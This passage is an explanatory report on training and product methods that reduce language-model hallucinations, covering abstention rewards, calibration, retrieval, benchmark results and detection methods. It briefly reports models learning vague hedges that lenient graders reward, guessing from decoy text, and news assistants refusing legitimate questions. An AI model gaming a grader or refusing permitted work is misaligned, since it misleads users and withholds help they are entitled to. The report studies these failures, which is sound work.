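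Zeng and colleagues score answers only against other answers, and adjust the reward for abstaining based on the mix of right, wrong and uncertain attempts at each question. Accuracy on attempted problems rose from 75% to 80% for Qwen and from 19% to 28% for Llama. Prompting alone raised it to 76% and 22%.

A developer can estimate the risk of collapse before training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that let a model choose between a certain reward and a larger one that it gets only if it succeeds. If the reward is 0.6 for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer, a model should keep answering as long as more than 60% of its attempts succeed. They tested this with abstention on grade-school mathematics and in six other settings that involved logic or faulty code. No run above the threshold collapsed. Some runs slightly below it also survived, because training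 raised the model's success rate before the safe option had replaced its attempts. This suggests training for accuracy first and making abstention more attractive later. On a logic task, that order kept the model attempting at least 67% of the cases it should have attempted, compared with 4–15% under the same reward without it.

### Answer rates that ignore the reward

In one experiment, changing *r* did not control how cautious models were in the way the derivation above predicts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained three models with Wei and colleagues' method, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The corresponding thresholds are 25%, 50% and 75%, so answer rates should have differed widely. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the three rates were within 5 percentage points of one another.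 For example, Qwen2.5 7B answered 52%, 51% and 47% of one set of factual questions. In the ninth combination, Llama answered 46% of questions with a reward of 0.5, which should have made it most cautious, and 38% with a reward of −0.5.

Part of the explanation may be that GRPO, in its standard form, divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If seven of eight attempts abstain and earn 0 and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the spread grows in proportion to the penalty. If the eighth is right instead, its adjusted score is +2.6. On questions that the model rarely attempts, training therefore favors answering whenever more than half of the attempts are right, although a penalty of 9 should require 90%. Che and colleagues confirmed this by calculation and in a language model. The models in Zhang and colleagues'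 experiment answered too often for this to be the full explanation.

In other experiments, models responded more strongly to the abstention reward. Jha and colleagues' models went from never abstaining to abstaining on 41% or 100% of questions. In Wei and colleagues' own tests on CRAG with search results, raising *r* from −0.5 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 15% to 34%. The increase from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by about 4 percentage points and right answers by about 6. The reward clearly affects how often a model answers, but developers cannot rely on the formula to predict the answer rate and would have to measure it after each training run. A later section compares this training with a separate confidence filter, whose threshold can be adjusted after training.

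### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and state how confident it is, and to leave the decision about abstaining until the model is in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward a model with

(1 if right, otherwise 0) − (*q* − (1 if right, otherwise 0))²,

where *q* is its stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to judge predictions of rain.

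In the earlier example, the model has a 60% chance of getting the question right. If it claims 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it averages 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible. The scoring therefore favors accurate confidence. It also favors better answers, because a model that states its true chance *p* of being right averages *p*². Using the Brier score alone would not work, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

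Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions whose answers required combining two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of those paragraphs. They compared training with their reward to training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and tested both versions of the model on six sets of questions from other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
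|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong plus confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy by about one point on the training task and did not lower it elsewhere. Ordinary training improved calibration on the training task, where the model had become more accurate, but worsened it on other subjects. It also left the model's stated confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the confidence reward, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time. That is a useful improvement, but a product that withheld low-confidence answers would still withhold many right ones.

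Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and calibration conflict. Damani and colleagues prove that a model that maximizes their reward is both as accurate and as well calibrated as it can be. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the two goals pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions during training, and they train for each goal separately. Both claims could be true, because the best possible model could achieve both goals even if they conflict during training.

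Che and colleagues recommend the same general approach as a remedy for collapse, because a model that must always answer cannot learn to stop answering. They give correctness twice the weight, because with equal weights the model has little incentive to improve on questions it almost always gets wrong. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of well-known questions that passed the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. But they measured this confidence from the network's internal activity and did not test whether the model could state it in words.

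### Training on preferences

Developers also train models on pairs of replies, one marked as better. To improve factual accuracy, they can mark a true statement as better than a false one, or an abstention as better than a guess. Pan and colleagues used one such method, direct preference optimization, to train Llama 3.1 8B to say "I don't know" rather than give a wrong answer to questions beyond its knowledge. The model abstained too often, and its accuracy on one set of known and unknown questions was 70%, while the other methods tested reached at least 87%.

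Ordinary preference training can increase wrong answers. In Wei and colleagues' tests without search, reinforcement learning from human feedback raised Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 58% and cut its right answers from 32% to 21%. A variant that bases preferences on what the model knows reduced wrong answers to 35%, and 25% were right. Both methods did worse than the simple three-outcome reward, though results from two small models are limited evidence about preference training in general.

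### New subjects and lenient graders

Abstention learned on one subject may not suit another. Before training, Llama solved 83% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, it solved 2% and abstained on 91%. The relabeling explains only part of the drop, since plain fine-tuning on the same questions also cut the score, to 16%. With Wei and colleagues' three-outcome training, Llama solved 85% and gave slightly fewer wrong answers than before training. Calibration transferred only in part. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on its training task and 0.21 on other subjects, though 0.21 was still about half the untrained model's error.

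Results may not carry over between models either. Pan and colleagues found that R-Tuning was among the best methods on some tests with Qwen3 8B but the weakest with Llama. When Zhang and colleagues ran Zeng and colleagues' method on Qwen3 8B, it did little to make the model answer less often where it was more likely to be wrong. The model answered 41% of the questions in one factual test, where 72% of its answers were wrong, and 46% in another, where 11% were wrong.

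The reward also depends on the grader's accuracy. For open-ended questions, the grader is usually another language model, which may give credit for a vague reply. Suppose it marks a hedge such as "probably somewhere in New England" as right 20% of the time and as an abstention otherwise. With *r* = 0, hedging then earns 0.2 on average, which is more than an honest "I don't know" earns, and more than answering earns whenever the model is less than 60% likely to be right. Reinforcement learning would tend to find and reinforce such replies. Che and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to answers that a program can check.

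Researchers can partly guard against this by grading the final test with a different model from the one used in training, as Zhang and colleagues did. Wei and colleagues' result hardly changed under three graders (18–20% wrong). Pan and colleagues used the same small model to grade both training and testing. In earlier checks, it had agreed with human graders 82% of the time.

### What laboratories report about released models

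OpenAI uses a grading model with web access to measure errors on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine gives figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card (a technical report published with a model). The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats another set of hallucination rates for the same models, which Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error | Hallucination rate relayed by the blog |
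|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on every measure. But GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on the first two measures and better on the third, so whether a newer model is an improvement can depend on the measure. The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer replies with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5.

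*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview gave the smallest share of wrong answers, 12.1%, and tended to express uncertainty instead.

These figures do not isolate the effect of abstention training, because a new release may also differ from the last in its pretraining data, size, reasoning and use of search. A lower error rate may mean that the model knows more, abstains more or makes fewer checkable claims. None of the OpenAI figures shows how many right answers were lost. An experiment like Wei and colleagues', which trains the same starting model with and without a reward for abstaining, would isolate the effect of that reward.

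For released models, the closest thing to such a comparison is Kalai and colleagues' test of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The two models answered about the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini guessed much more often. OpenAI probably changed something in post-training that made the newer model abstain more, but it has not said which method it used.

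## Giving the model sources through retrieval and web search

A model that declines to give a birthday it never learned avoids an error, but the user still doesn't have the birthday. The company building the product can often do better by giving the model a document that contains the answer and requiring it to base its reply on that document, which researchers call grounding. If the documents come from a collection the company has chosen, this is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Many products search the web instead.

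Grounding nearly eliminates errors on questions whose answers are easy to find online. It helps less with questions that require close reading of a source, and it doesn't stop a model from guessing when the sources lack the answer.

### From question to citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The model first turns the question into a search query, which is easy here. If the user then asks "Who supervised it?", the model has to add Kalai's name to the query because the new question doesn't contain it.

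A search program then looks for matching documents. Some programs rank documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Others convert the query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so a search for "dissertation" can also find "doctoral thesis". The typical failure at this step is finding nothing relevant, because the page doesn't exist, is outside the collection or uses unexpected terms.

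Whole documents are often too long for the model to read, so the product selects a few passages. It may pick a poor source or cut a good one badly. For example, the paper by Kalai and colleagues includes the chatbots' three false dissertation titles. A passage from it could show a false title beside Kalai's name but leave out the sentence explaining that the title is false.

The model writes its answer from these passages, and it may misread a correct source, as Apple's model did with the BBC's story. Finally, the model attaches citations, which can lead to real pages that do not support its claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim cited the SimpleQA paper, which requires answers that do not change over time. A reader has to read the cited paper to find this kind of error, whereas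 searching for a title can expose an invented paper.

The steps also interact. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search programs with four models and asked 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim the evidence did not support.

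| Model | GDPR, search by words | GDPR, search by meaning | Civil code, search by words | Civil code, search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 36% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 21% | 41% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 48% | 46% | 32% |

GPT-5 did better with the keyword search, and GPT-4 did better with the semantic search. A builder therefore has to test search programs with the model that will read the results to find the best one.

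### Missing knowledge and the habit of guessing

Let *s* be the share of questions for which the selected passages contain the answer. Let *m* be the chance that the model answers wrongly even so, and *g* the chance that it gives a wrong answer when the passages don't contain the right one. The share of questions answered wrongly is then

*w* = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *g*.

Better search raises *s*, and training a model to abstain lowers *g*. Suppose a model misreads 2% of the answers it is given and gives wrong answers to 80% of the questions for which it has no source.

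| Product | *s* | *g* | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Search | 90% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Better search | 95% | 80% | 5.9% |
| No search, cautious model | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Search, cautious model | 90% | 20% | 3.8% |

Search lowers the guessing model's rate of wrong answers by 70 percentage points, but the cautious model's by only 16. It also replaces most of those errors with correct answers, whereas caution would only replace them with abstentions. With search in place, the guessing model still answers 9.8% of questions wrongly, and 8 of those 9.8 points come from the one question in ten that the search did not cover. Making the model more cautious would then reduce errors more than halving the number of failed searches.

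The formula treats *g* as fixed, but retrieved text could raise or lower it. The model might report that it found nothing if a page has nothing related to the answer, but a page on the right subject that lacks the detail the user wants might contain something that looks like the answer.

### Questions with a findable answer

Search has its largest measured effects on facts that many websites repeat. Two charts from 2025, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, cover the same models with and without web access. On FActScore, a test that checks each claim in a written biography, the hallucination rates (false claims as a share of all claims) were:

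| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Search cut o4-mini's error rate by almost 33 percentage points. The model's tendency to guess, which had caused so many errors on SimpleQA, mattered far less once it could look people up. The stronger gpt-5-thinking had little room to improve. On another OpenAI test, which asks for long explanations of general concepts, search lowered its error rate only from 1.1% to 0.7%.

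SimpleQA is close to solved when models can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for gpt-5-thinking with web access and note that about 3% of the benchmark's questions or answers are faulty.

Search also narrows the differences between models. Google's FACTS benchmark has one set of questions to answer from memory and another to answer with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives launch scores of 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search for Claude Opus 4.5, 55.8% and 77.7% for GPT-5, and 76.4% and 83.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between Gemini and Claude was 46 points from memory and 11 with search. Because the question sets differ, the scores do not measure how much search helped any one model. Hacks/Hackers also points out that Google made both the benchmark and the model that scored highest on it.

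### Questions whose answer is not in the source

Models do much worse when they receive a relevant page that lacks the requested fact. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a small September 2026 test by a marketplace where AI agents sell services to one another. The testers built pairs of web pages that were identical except that one omitted a row containing a fact, such as a product's current price. Both pages contained a decoy, such as an old price marked "Was $493.00".

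On the pages without the fact, 16 models filled in the missing field 71% of the time on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 14 of 36 pages and GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 of 36. Instructing the models to leave missing fields empty and not guess reduced the average to 20%. Without that instruction, no model was close to zero. Each model had only one run, so small differences between models mean little.

Another test gave much better results. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) measured whether models invent evidence for a metric that doesn't appear in a very long document. GPT-5.5 avoided this in 98% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81%. The decoys in the first test are a likely reason for the difference. A model can plausibly substitute an old price for a current one, and an empty field in a form may prompt it to supply a value. Search results resemble the first test more than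 the second, because a search program selects pages that look relevant.

A question can also rest on a false assumption. For example, someone might ask which article of the GDPR imposes a particular duty when none does. The right response is to reject the assumption, but the search will still return articles about similar duties. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on such questions in a set of 142 that legal experts wrote for them. The main benchmark contained only 13 questions of this kind, too few to give a reliable rate.

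None of these tests compares a model's responses to the same unanswerable questions with and without search, so they cannot show whether search makes guessing on such questions more or less common. They do show that a model given a relevant page still has to notice what information the page lacks. Training can help with this, since the abstention reward also changed how often Wei and colleagues' models abstained when given search results.

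### HalluHard: conversations with checkable citations

Most of these tests ask for a single fact or cover well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to resemble harder professional use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the model's first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model must cite a source for each factual claim.

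In law, research and medicine, the checking works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the individual claims and their citations. Fan and colleagues sampled five claims per reply, from 100 conversations in each subject.
2. A search program looks for the cited source and related evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. The checker opens the web pages and PDFs in full and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
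4. A model decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either test fails.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so for these the checker looks for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist. If it finds even one, it counts the whole reply as a hallucination.

The checker's main improvement on earlier methods is that it opens the full source, where they relied on the short extracts that search engines display. On about 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with the consensus of two human readers 97% of the time about whether a source existed, and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The readers agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time. The rates below could therefore be off by several points.

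Fan and colleagues ran two leading models of early 2026 with and without search. The figures are percentages of claims, except for programming, where they are percentages of replies.

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
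| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But the rates without search overstate how often the models made false claims, because a model without search has to cite from memory, and a true claim with a misremembered citation counts as a hallucination. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better citations rather than fewer false claims.

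Although search helped on average, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Some of the legal questions come from bar exams and require applying a rule to invented facts, which may explain why search helped GPT-5.2 so little there.

GPT-5.2 had the lower average rate without search, but Opus 4.5 had the lower rate with it. A company that compared the two models without search, as AA-Omniscience does, could pick the worse one for a product that searches.

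Fan and colleagues also separated the two kinds of failure on the research questions. A single claim can fail both ways.

| Model | Cited source wrong or missing | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models rarely cited a wrong or invented source, and they did so at about the same rate. But more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what the source supported. Fan and colleagues note that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. In those cases, a model may have read only the abstract and filled in the details.

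The choice of sources probably explains some of the gap between the models. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. An encyclopedia page is easier to read in full and to summarize faithfully, but a specialist would often prefer the paper. A test of whether citations support claims does not measure whether the model chose the better source.

In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates also rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared. In programming, the rate fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower.

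In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about obscure but real paintings and papers and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to make things up about the real ones, possibly because a few traces of the real items in the training data led the models to guess. This is a reason to use search, since an obscure painting in a local gallery, unlike an invented one, probably has a web page somewhere.

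Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since these tests, so the absolute rates are probably out of date. The pattern of failures may last longer, because a larger model still can't check a claim against a document that the product doesn't let it open.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy grounded AI products. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports that one seller, Casetext, advertised "eliminating" hallucinations, while Thomson Reuters advertised avoiding them and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. The Stanford team tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their plan beforehand, so they could not choose the questions or measures to suit the results.

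The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did as a general chatbot. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that the source it cited did not support it. People sometimes misread the range as the share of answers that cited invented cases. Das and colleagues summarize the result as about one query in six, which is only the bottom of the range. The test dates from May 2024, so the range is weak evidence of how the same companies' current products perform.

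Newer legal tests use different systems and measure different things. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* found unsupported claims in 8% to 48% of answers, but it tested eight systems built by researchers, and an unsupported claim can still be true. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. Only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported, but one answer in five contained at least one. Questions typical of legal experts generally produced fewer hallucinations than questions typical of ordinary citizens, who are less able to spot them.

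*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which New Jersey's public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads. The documents were a small set of relevant briefs, so finding the right source should have been easy, but 66% of the replies had problems. These included invented citations and missed legal nuances, as well as incomplete or overly wordy replies, so the figure is closer to the share of replies a lawyer would have had to fix than to a hallucination rate.

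Even a citation that passes HalluHard's check may mislead a lawyer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it for the relevant court, place, date and stage of the case. A quotation from an overruled decision can match its source but misstate current law. To catch this error, a product needs records of which decisions are still good law, and the model has to use them. Lawyers who file unchecked citations can face sanctions whether the fault lies in the records or in the model's use of them.

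### News and medical assistants

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of how assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated replies in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

EBU (2025) reported in the accompanying press release that 45% of the replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of replies, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, more than twice the share of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier that year. The raters were journalists judging how assistants handle journalism,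 and publishers have a commercial dispute with the companies that make the assistants, but the error categories are specific enough for others to check.

A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC breaks the sourcing errors down further. Assistants invented links, made unverifiable claims about sources, and credited syndicated stories to the wrong outlet. The toolkit also lists refusals to answer legitimate news questions, so these products can also abstain too often.

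In medicine, HalluHard gives the most direct evidence that search helps. Search reduced hallucinations by 56 points for Opus 4.5 and 25 for GPT-5.2. But finding the right guideline may not be enough. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks and had physicians examine the remaining errors. Between 64% and 72% of these were attributed to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than missing knowledge. If a model confuses which symptom came first, another document about the disease is unlikely to help. General-purpose models also gave more hallucination-free replies than models specialized in medicine (a median of 77% against 51%), so a specialist corpus does not guarantee better answers.

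### What search costs and when to use it by default

Searching for sources and reading them usually costs little. For Fan and colleagues' checker, the searches for ten replies containing about 120 claims in total cost $0.11, or roughly a cent per reply. The builder also pays for every word the model reads. In *Calling the AI bluff*, reading 84 short pages cost between $0.003 and $0.17, depending on the model. A frontier model reading long PDFs would cost far more.

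Searching also makes the user wait, since the model cannot write a grounded answer until the search has finished, and each further search adds to the delay. Checking the citations takes even longer. Two graduate students needed about ten hours to check HalluHard's 120 claims by hand, or about five minutes per claim. Citations make checking possible, but a product that adds them leaves most of that work to the reader.

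Whether search is worth paying for depends mostly on the questions. Suppose it adds two cents to a reply containing ten claims. On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's unsupported claims by about 23 per 100 claims, so the builder would pay less than a cent for each one avoided. On OpenAI's questions about general concepts, gpt-5-thinking made 0.4 fewer false claims per 100 with search, so each one avoided would cost about 50 cents. That is cheap for a hospital but too expensive for someone settling a bet, particularly if search makes every reply take longer.

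Spending the money on longer reasoning instead of search would not reliably reduce hallucinations as much. On HalluHard's legal questions, raising Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its hallucination rate only from 46.2% to 44.8%, while search lowered it to 33.0%.

A product should search by default if its users mostly ask about recent events, obscure facts or an organization's own documents, or if a wrong answer could do serious harm. Searching is less necessary for well-known facts when the model is strong, and unnecessary when the user wants a poem or a shorter version of their own text.

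Many builders let the model decide when to search, which saves money. But models that often guess on AA-Omniscience, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, might also skip searches they need. A builder can check for this by comparing the product with a version that always searches.

The builder must also decide what happens when a search fails. If the product requires an answer every time, the model will have to guess from memory or from a page that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer. A message that no source was found, with links to the closest pages, gives the user somewhere to continue looking.

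## Checking answers before the user sees them

When a search finds nothing useful, or the product has no search, the builder can still check an answer before showing it. Most checks score how likely each answer is to be right, and the product withholds any answer that scores below a cutoff. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the product could instead show the answer with a warning or look for better sources.

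Researchers usually rate these scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 100% means every right answer scores better than every wrong one, and 50% is no better than chance.

### Asking the same question again

A consistency check scores an answer by how often the model repeats it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used these steps:

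1. Ask the question once at the model's least random setting and keep the answer.
2. Ask it ten more times with more randomness.
3. Have the model judge whether each of the ten answers matches the first.
4. Show the first answer if enough of them match, and otherwise abstain.

The model needs the question in step 3, because "Paris" and "London" are equally good answers to a request for a European capital but not to a question about France. A program that compares only the wording works at best for very short answers, since a model rarely phrases a sentence the same way twice. The version that uses the least compute asks the question only twice, and a later section reports its measured effect on four frontier models.

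### Semantic entropy

Counting matches ignores how the other answers are spread. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, takes this into account. It samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then computes

SE = −Σ *p_k* ln *p_k*,

where *p_k* is the share of answers in group *k*. This is the simpler "discrete" version. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the two perform about equally well, and the simpler one needs only the text of the answers.

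Suppose a product asks a model ten times in which year Adam Kalai finished his doctorate. Nine answers mean 2001, in various wordings, and one says 2002:

SE = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33.

Another model names five different years, each twice:

SE = −5 × (0.2 ln 0.2) = ln 5 = 1.61.

The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, which gives 0.14 for the first model and 0.70 for the second. A system with a cutoff between those values would show the first model's answer and withhold the second's.

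Entropy can distinguish sets of answers that a simple count cannot. If ten answers split five to five, the entropy is 0.69. If five agree and the other five all differ from one another, it is 1.50, though the largest group is still half the set. But entropy describes the whole set of answers, not the one the product shows. In the earlier example, it is 0.33 even if the product shows "2002", so the product should take its answer from the largest group.

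Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old. Some of the method's mistakes came from how it grouped answers. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the groups can also depend on the order in which the program reads the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

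### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. To build one, a developer collects answers, labels them right or wrong, and fits the weights **w** and *b* in

P(wrong) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of activations and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read the activations before the model writes its answer from those that read them afterwards. Either kind costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. But companies that sell access to closed models generally don't expose activations, so only the laboratory itself or a builder using an open model can use a probe directly.

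In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label which of these details were invented in long answers from five open models, then trained the probes on about 25,000 labeled answers. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 90%.

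At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the true details, this stronger probe caught 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 16 true details and 4 false ones, it would on average flag about three of the false details and one or two of the true ones. The probe looks for invented items, so it may miss a false link between two real ones, such as a real author credited with someone else's book.

A probe trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC within 2 to 4 percentage points of what it achieved on the original model's text. A developer using a closed model could therefore run its answers through a smaller open model and apply a probe there, though this requires running a second model.

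*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROC of six methods for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in that order.

| Method | Answering questions | Answering from retrieved text | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 68 / 62 | 61 / 64 | 56 / 52 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 72 / 77 | 73 / 57 | 64 / 60 |
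| Probability of the answer's words | 76 / 67 | 71 / 69 | 64 / 55 |
| Agreement between samples | 74 / 63 | 71 / 68 | 64 / 59 |
| Semantic entropy | 63 / 59 | 51 / 61 | 52 / 52 |
| Activation probe (SAPLMA) | 81 / 81 | 78 / 73 | 67 / 65 |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the difference. The probe did best in every column, but its training examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, which gave it an advantage. Farquhar and colleagues found that their own probe got worse when the subject changed. Other methods that read activations did no better than chance on some tasks, so access to a model's internals does not guarantee a good detector. None of the six methods worked well on summaries.

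*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the probe's AUROC on question answering was 81% with Llama 3.1 8B but 65% with Qwen3 8B.

### Models that answer despite internal signs of ignorance

If a probe can tell from a model's activations that an answer is probably wrong, why does the model still give it? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a related puzzle in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, some of which had no definite answer and others of which came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

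Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word it could write. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracting the highest among words that begin an abstention. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 81%, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models' scores therefore contained some information about whether a question was unanswerable, though part of it may have come from how the questions were worded.

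Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each component of the network to find which ones were behind this decision. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with added pressure to turn every dial up and then with pressure to turn them all down. Components whose dials resisted the pressure made up the "commit-abstain circuit", typically about 5% of the network. Those that favored answering tended to act early, while the push towards abstaining came mostly in the last fifth of the network and was often too weak to reverse the decision.

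They tested cause and effect by strengthening each group of components up to threefold.

| Components strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those favoring answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those favoring abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

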